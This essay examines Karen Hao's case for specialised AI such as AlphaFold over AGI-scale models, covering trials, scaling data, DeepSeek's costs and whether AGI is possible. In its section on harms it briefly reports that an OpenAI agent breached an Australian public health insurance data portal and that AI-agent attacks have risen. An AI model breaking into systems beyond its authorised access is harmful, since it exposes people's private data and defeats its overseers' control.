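Some researchers worry that AI systems for biology could help someone make a dangerous protein or a more harmful virus. The worry applies more to systems that design new proteins than to AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape of a protein whose sequence the user already has. Still, Hill and Stein note that DeepMind left viral proteins out of the database for safety reasons. The precaution was limited, since DeepMind had also released the AlphaFold 2 code for anyone to run.

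DeepMind was more restrictive with AlphaFold 3. When it released the model in May 2024, it kept the code private and offered a website where researchers could make a limited number of predictions a day for non-commercial work. Many scientists objected that they could not check or build on the results, and six months later DeepMind released the code for academic use. Companies other than Google and Isomorphic still could not use AlphaFold 3 in late 2025, according to Kahn. Since academics anywhere can use it but rival drug companies cannot, the restriction looks designed mainly to protect Isomorphic's business. The free database fits Hao's argument against corporate control much better than AlphaFold 3 does.

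### Medical imaging

Hao's other usual example, AI that looks for early signs of breast cancer, has better evidence of a benefit to patients. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in The Lancet on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists used a specialised AI system to examine one group's mammograms, while two radiologists examined each mammogram in the other group without AI. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other, with no more false alarms. In earlier results from the trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

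Screening finds some tumours that would never have caused illness, so finding more cancers does not necessarily help the women who have them. A fall in the number of cancers that appear between screenings is a better sign of benefit, because those cancers were either missed by screening or grew quickly. They were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial does not yet show that AI saves lives, but it did test the tool on patients against ordinary care, which nobody has done with a drug from Isomorphic. Hao's case for health benefits would be stronger if she led with mammography and used AlphaFold as her example of scientific progress.

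### What general-purpose AI has to its credit

General-purpose AI also has measurable benefits. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer-support workers who received a chat assistant built on one of OpenAI's language models. The workers resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. Hill and Stein point out that such gains in particular jobs do not necessarily show up across the economy.

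Scientists report benefits too. The 637 US and UK scientists surveyed in *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. People are not very good at estimating the time they save, and Google and DeepMind, which sell AI, took part in the study. Scientists also use specialised models, so some of the savings may not come from chatbots. But even two hours a week would be a substantial benefit across a whole profession.

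About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk. AlphaFold seems to have run into the same difficulty. It gave biologists millions of structures, but people still have to do the experiments and clinical trials.

The harms of general-purpose AI are also better documented than AlphaFold's. Hao describes the pollution it causes and the treatment of data workers, but its use has also caused harm. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent, a model able to act on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Australia's public health insurance system in June 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. A model that can write any program can write a malicious one, so some of this risk comes from generality itself. AlphaFold cannot break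 into a computer, which is an advantage of specialised tools.

### Why AlphaFold and ChatGPT are hard to compare

Comparing AlphaFold's Nobel Prize with ChatGPT's mixed record means comparing the best result of specialised AI with the average result of general-purpose AI, so it does not show that specialised AI is the better investment. People talk about AlphaFold because it succeeded, and they rarely discuss the specialised models that did not work, or that worked but made little difference. ChatGPT's record covers everything that more than a billion people do with it each week, including a great deal that is trivial and some that is harmful.

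AlphaFold is unusual even among specialised AI systems in its own field. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared it with other leading AI systems for predicting protein structure. Papers that cited AlphaFold were almost twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in clinical research, while the increase for papers that cited the other systems was about half as large. Researchers who built on those other systems also saw no significant increase in citations once Ampudia Vicente and Richardson adjusted for differences between fields. They had chosen these systems partly because other scientists cited them often, so the average specialised model has probably achieved even less.

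A fairer comparison would set the best results of each approach side by side, or weigh everything developers have spent on specialised models, including failed ones, against the resulting benefits. Either would require some way of comparing the value of a new protein structure with that of an hour of a scientist's time. The second is more useful for assessing Hao's recommendation about where to put money and talent, because funders can't pick out in advance only the projects that will turn out like AlphaFold.

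## Whether AlphaFold is an alternative to AGI or a product of the same pursuit

Hao's argument depends on AlphaFold being a different kind of project from the pursuit of AGI. She told Democracy Now! that DeepMind developed it "before it got caught up in this huge race" to build what she calls everything machines. If AlphaFold came out of the same pursuit, it is harder to present as the alternative.

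### What DeepMind was trying to do

Hao is right about the race, since AlphaFold 2 won at CASP in 2020 and Google declared a "code red" over ChatGPT only in late 2022 (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). In an early 2023 interview with Scientific American, *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, Hassabis said that DeepMind had its own language models but had not released them, partly because it was still checking how they could go wrong.

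But DeepMind wanted AGI long before the race began. The slides for Hassabis's Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), describe the company as a research lab founded in 2010 "to build AGI". According to the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, DeepMind described its mission in its early years as solving artificial intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. The company started with games because they made it easy to test general learning methods. Hassabis says the AlphaFold project began roughly the day after he returned in 2016 from Seoul, where DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol.

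DeepMind, an AGI company, gave AlphaFold money, skilled people and patience. About six months after CASP in 2018, the team realised that the first AlphaFold would never be accurate enough and started again. For the next six months to a year, the new system was worse than the old one. Hassabis told Scientific American that the company persisted because it had been through similar periods with its game-playing systems. Academic groups had been entering CASP since 1994 without reaching the accuracy the team wanted, and few of them could have paid a large team for a year while its new system performed worse than the old one.

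Hao can reply that the system relied little on generality. It had 32 component algorithms, and DeepMind brought in biologists, chemists and biophysicists to help design it. Hassabis said in the same interview that "the end goal was to develop things like AlphaFold", with games as preparation. I think this reply mostly works, because although an AGI company built AlphaFold, nothing in the design required AGI to exist or even be possible. The history is a problem only for the stronger claim that specialised successes would have come just as soon without anyone pursuing AGI.

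### The break-up of the AlphaFold team

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Most of the original authors had moved to other work over the previous year, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Some joined projects built around Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, while others went to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or Isomorphic Labs. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. The public database and prediction server are still available.

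DeepMind describes the break-up of the AlphaFold team as a change of strategy. Pushmeet Kohli, its vice president of research, said that for nine years the company had organised its projects around grand challenges, each with a concrete goal, and that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind now also builds Gemini-based systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team* (2026) connects the break-up to Google's decision to put more of its resources into Gemini. Moult, the co-founder of CASP, was not surprised. He told Randolph that DeepMind had chosen a problem with a clear test of success and had then succeeded at it.

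Jumper had already left protein research by then. Earlier in the year he and a colleague, Jonas Adler, had joined a Google team trying to improve the company's AI coding. In June he announced that he was moving to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, and Adler and another AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, followed. *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jumper thanked Hassabis for taking "a real chance" on him. According to *诺奖得主、AlphaFold之父投奔Anthropic！谷歌48小时连跑俩大将* (听雨, 2026), he gave no reason for leaving. DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because of rivals' aggressive offers, frustration at being behind, and hopes of getting rich from shares in companies about to go public. Any of these might apply to Jumper, but nobody has shown that they do.

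Hao could fairly use this as evidence that general-purpose AI draws talent away from specialised work, since a Nobel laureate in protein science spent his last months at DeepMind on software that writes code. The evidence is weaker for the team as a whole, because they had largely finished their task and many of them still work on specialised problems. Hassabis doesn't appear to see general-purpose AI and specialised work as rivals. In August he gave up the title of chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and its parent company's chief scientist. He told staff at the time that AGI was close and that he would spend more time at Isomorphic, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

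The episode supports Hao's premise that scaling is a choice. DeepMind had another strategy that had worked, and it changed course while under pressure from competitors.

### How many problems resemble protein folding

Even if talent returned to specialised projects, those projects would need suitable problems. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis says DeepMind looks for problems with far too many possible answers to try one by one, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn which answers are plausible, and a clear objective to score them against. Protein folding met all of these conditions, though Hassabis calls the 150,000 or so known structures "just about enough" data.

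It also helped that the question stayed the same. Christian Anfinsen's experiments showed that, under the right conditions, a protein's sequence determines its shape, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains. A structure measured correctly decades ago is therefore still a good training example.

Weather forecasting is a good match because meteorologists have decades of observations, the physics doesn't change, and anyone can check a forecast against the actual weather within days. Hassabis's Nobel slides list a DeepMind forecasting model from 2023 as the state of the art. Hao includes forecasting extreme weather among the climate uses she cites, so this example supports her case. Extreme weather is a weaker match, though, because it is rare and a warming climate produces some events with no close precedent in the records.

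Her main climate proposal, fitting more renewable energy into the grid, only partly qualifies. Predicting how much power a wind farm will produce tomorrow is much like forecasting the weather. Running a grid is harder to pose as a single question, because operators have to balance cost against reliability and the system changes whenever someone connects a new plant or power line. Much of the difficulty also lies outside prediction. Hao told Democracy Now! that data centres can't run on solar power around the clock because there is not enough energy storage. A better model would help operators use the batteries they have, but it wouldn't remove the need to build more.

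Drug discovery also includes some problems that resemble protein folding and some that don't. Whether a molecule binds to a protein is a clear question that a laboratory can answer fairly quickly. Finding out whether the molecule makes patients better without harming them takes years, and there are far fewer examples to learn from. Hassabis hopes to cut drug development from about ten years to months, but clinical trials are the part that looks least like protein folding.

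Hao's case doesn't depend on every project matching AlphaFold, though. Many modest successes could add up to a large benefit, and even Hassabis, who has every reason to think AGI important, says that "a lot of problems" meet his conditions using today's techniques. Where the missing condition is data, she could recommend funding measurements instead of models. That would be slower and less glamorous, but the history of the Protein Data Bank suggests that it can be worthwhile.

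### Scale within biology

Biologists have also started scaling up, which is another difficulty for Hao's case. A protein language model learns from sequences alone. It learns by filling in hidden amino acids, as AlphaFold 2 did for part of its training, and to do this well it has to learn which amino acids tend to occur together. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, found that one such model, ESM-2, predicts structure by relying on patterns that evolution has left in the sequences. It is uncertain how much of the underlying physics such models capture.

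AlphaFold 2 looks up related sequences each time it makes a prediction. A protein language model stores much of the same information in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A larger model can store more of it, which is probably one reason size helps.

ESMFold2, which the non-profit institute Biohub released in May 2026, takes this approach. It uses a language model called ESMC, which has 6 billion parameters and learned from about 2.8 billion sequences, according to Biohub. A further network turns what ESMC has learned into a structure. Biohub trained that network on the PDB and on structures from the AlphaFold database, so ESMFold2 depends partly on AlphaFold's predictions.

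Training ESMC took 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP, according to AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*. That is about 80 times the estimate for AlphaFold 2 and close to the figure for GPT-3. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the language model improves the quality of the predicted structures by roughly the same amount.

On a test of how antibodies attach to their targets, ESMFold2 got 50 per cent of the structures acceptably right from the sequence alone. AlphaFold 3, which also had related sequences, got 47 per cent. Each figure has a margin of two points, so this is close to a tie. With related sequences, ESMFold2 reached 53 per cent. Biohub also used it to predict 1.1 billion structures, more than five times as many as the AlphaFold database holds.

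Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that outside scientists were impressed but had some reservations. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University wanted to know how well ESMFold2 handles proteins very unlike known ones, a weakness of the first version. Sergey Ovchinnikov of MIT saw the new collection as a supplement to AlphaFold's database, not a replacement.

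Size also helps models built more like AlphaFold. *SeedFold* (2025) reports that widening such a model's layers consistently helped more than adding layers, and that one of the enlarged models did better than AlphaFold 3 on antibodies and their targets.

So Hao can't assume that specialised AI will stay small. She could reasonably answer that scaling within biology is still far smaller than scaling at OpenAI. ESMC used only about 1 per cent of the computing power estimated for GPT-4. On modern chips costing $3 an hour and running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, its training run would cost about $500,000. That is only about ten times the earlier estimate for AlphaFold 2, which applied the same hourly price to chips about an eighth as fast. A charity can afford that, and Biohub has released the model for anyone to use.

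Larger models are not always better in this field either. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* notes that larger models gain little unless the training data grows too, and that smaller ones take less compute to run. Biohub says in *ESM Cambrian* that its ESMC models match or beat far larger models of the previous generation. Scaling when it helps would fit this evidence better than a preference for small models, and it would still rule out scale at all costs.

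### General-purpose models that do specialised work

Time calls AlphaFold "almost hopelessly narrow" by the AI industry's standards. Its narrowness would not matter much to Hao's case if specialised tools were always better at their own tasks, but general-purpose models have begun to do some of those tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes how its general-purpose models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The proteins were meant to attach to a chosen target, which is a different task from AlphaFold's. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026). Specialised models helped the general-purpose models by supplying some of the sequences and helping to choose the candidates.

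Biohub also designed proteins for five targets with ESMFold2. Tamarind Bio's *ESMFold2 and ESM-C* reports success rates of up to 70 per cent for small binding proteins and 21 per cent for antibody fragments. Tamarind offers the model to its customers, and the two groups' tests may have differed in difficulty, so these numbers don't prove that the specialised model is better. But given these rates, a laboratory that wants a binding protein has little reason to abandon specialised tools. It is new, though, for a model built for no particular task in biology to design such proteins.

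Mathematics is a harder case for Hao. 3-SAT is the old problem of deciding whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a set of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Computer scientists widely assumed that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI disproved this. Anthropic published its own disproof in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and says that a Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input.

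No one had a specialised model for that problem, and it is hard to see how anyone would have trained one, because there was no archive of similar discoveries to learn from. If new mathematics is worth doing, then the claim that specialised tools suffice for everything worth doing with AI is false.

Hao's more modest claim still holds, because a proof about 3-SAT doesn't reduce what AlphaFold or mammography can do. She might add that a proof can't settle the problems she cares about most, such as disease and climate change. Like protein structures, proofs and binding proteins have clear tests of success. General-purpose models have reduced the need for problem-specific datasets, but they still do best where someone can check the answer.

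OpenAI's protein work also suggests that "alternative" is the wrong word. A general-purpose model reasoned about the design, and specialised models did some of the work. If that arrangement becomes common, better general models will increase demand for tools like AlphaFold.

### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

Hao's other example, the Chinese model DeepSeek, is evidence about cost. She told Democracy Now! that it matched American models with "two orders of magnitude less computational resources" and cost around $6 million to train, while OpenAI was spending hundreds of millions or even tens of billions of dollars on a model.

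The $6 million comes from the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. According to the report, this covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments, so it can't be compared with a company's whole research budget. Hao's upper figure for OpenAI is also too high. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for all its research and training in 2025 was $9 billion, so no single model could have cost tens of billions.

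The saving in computing power depends on the comparison. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard approximation, six operations per parameter per token, gives:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a sixth of the outside estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost two years earlier, and about 35 to 170 times less than the range for GPT-4.5. Hao's hundredfold figure is possible only if V3 is compared with the largest models of the time and treated as their equal.

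Still, DeepSeek used only a sixth of GPT-4's computing power, which supports her view that companies had exaggerated how much they needed. But DeepSeek is a poor example of the kind of AI she wants. It took roughly a thousand times as much computing power as AlphaFold 2, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens rather than a small, curated dataset. It is also a general-purpose model, so it can show that such models need less computing power than OpenAI used, but not that people can do without them. The technical report names AGI as the company's ultimate goal.

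### Whether AGI is possible

Critics can also object that Hao dismisses AGI without arguing that it is impossible. She told Democracy Now! that there is no scientific evidence that anyone can develop AGI, and suggested that AI researchers think the mind is computational because they are so similar to one another that their own behaviour is easy to compute. Her suggestion may explain why they believe this, but it gives no reason to think they are wrong.

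Hao would need to answer some opposing arguments. Hassabis says in his conversation with Manyika that the human brain proves general intelligence can exist, and that a brain can be viewed as an approximate computer. He also proposes a test for AGI: train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He says that current systems would clearly fail, and that whether scaling alone could reach AGI is an open question. The argument from the brain is a reason to think AGI is possible, though it doesn't show that AGI is near or that OpenAI's method will produce it. The results in mathematics also make it harder to say that there is no evidence of progress.

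Hao's best reply is that most of her case doesn't depend on whether AGI is possible. The turbines in Memphis pollute the air either way. She says the communities she reported on, from artists to water activists in Chile, all described losing the ability to decide their own future. In her account, both the people who expect AGI to bring utopia and those who fear it will destroy humanity conclude that they must control the technology themselves. That conclusion doesn't follow from AGI being possible, and if such a system is coming, it matters even more who controls it.

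This is a good reply about control, but it doesn't settle where the money should go. A real chance that AGI could cure many diseases would be a reason to accept some present harms, though not to impose them on people who never agreed to them. If there is a real chance that it could cause a catastrophe, that would be a stronger reason to stop than any concern about water or electricity. Hao can leave the question open when she argues that the public should have a say, but not when she compares the value of AGI research with that of another AlphaFold.
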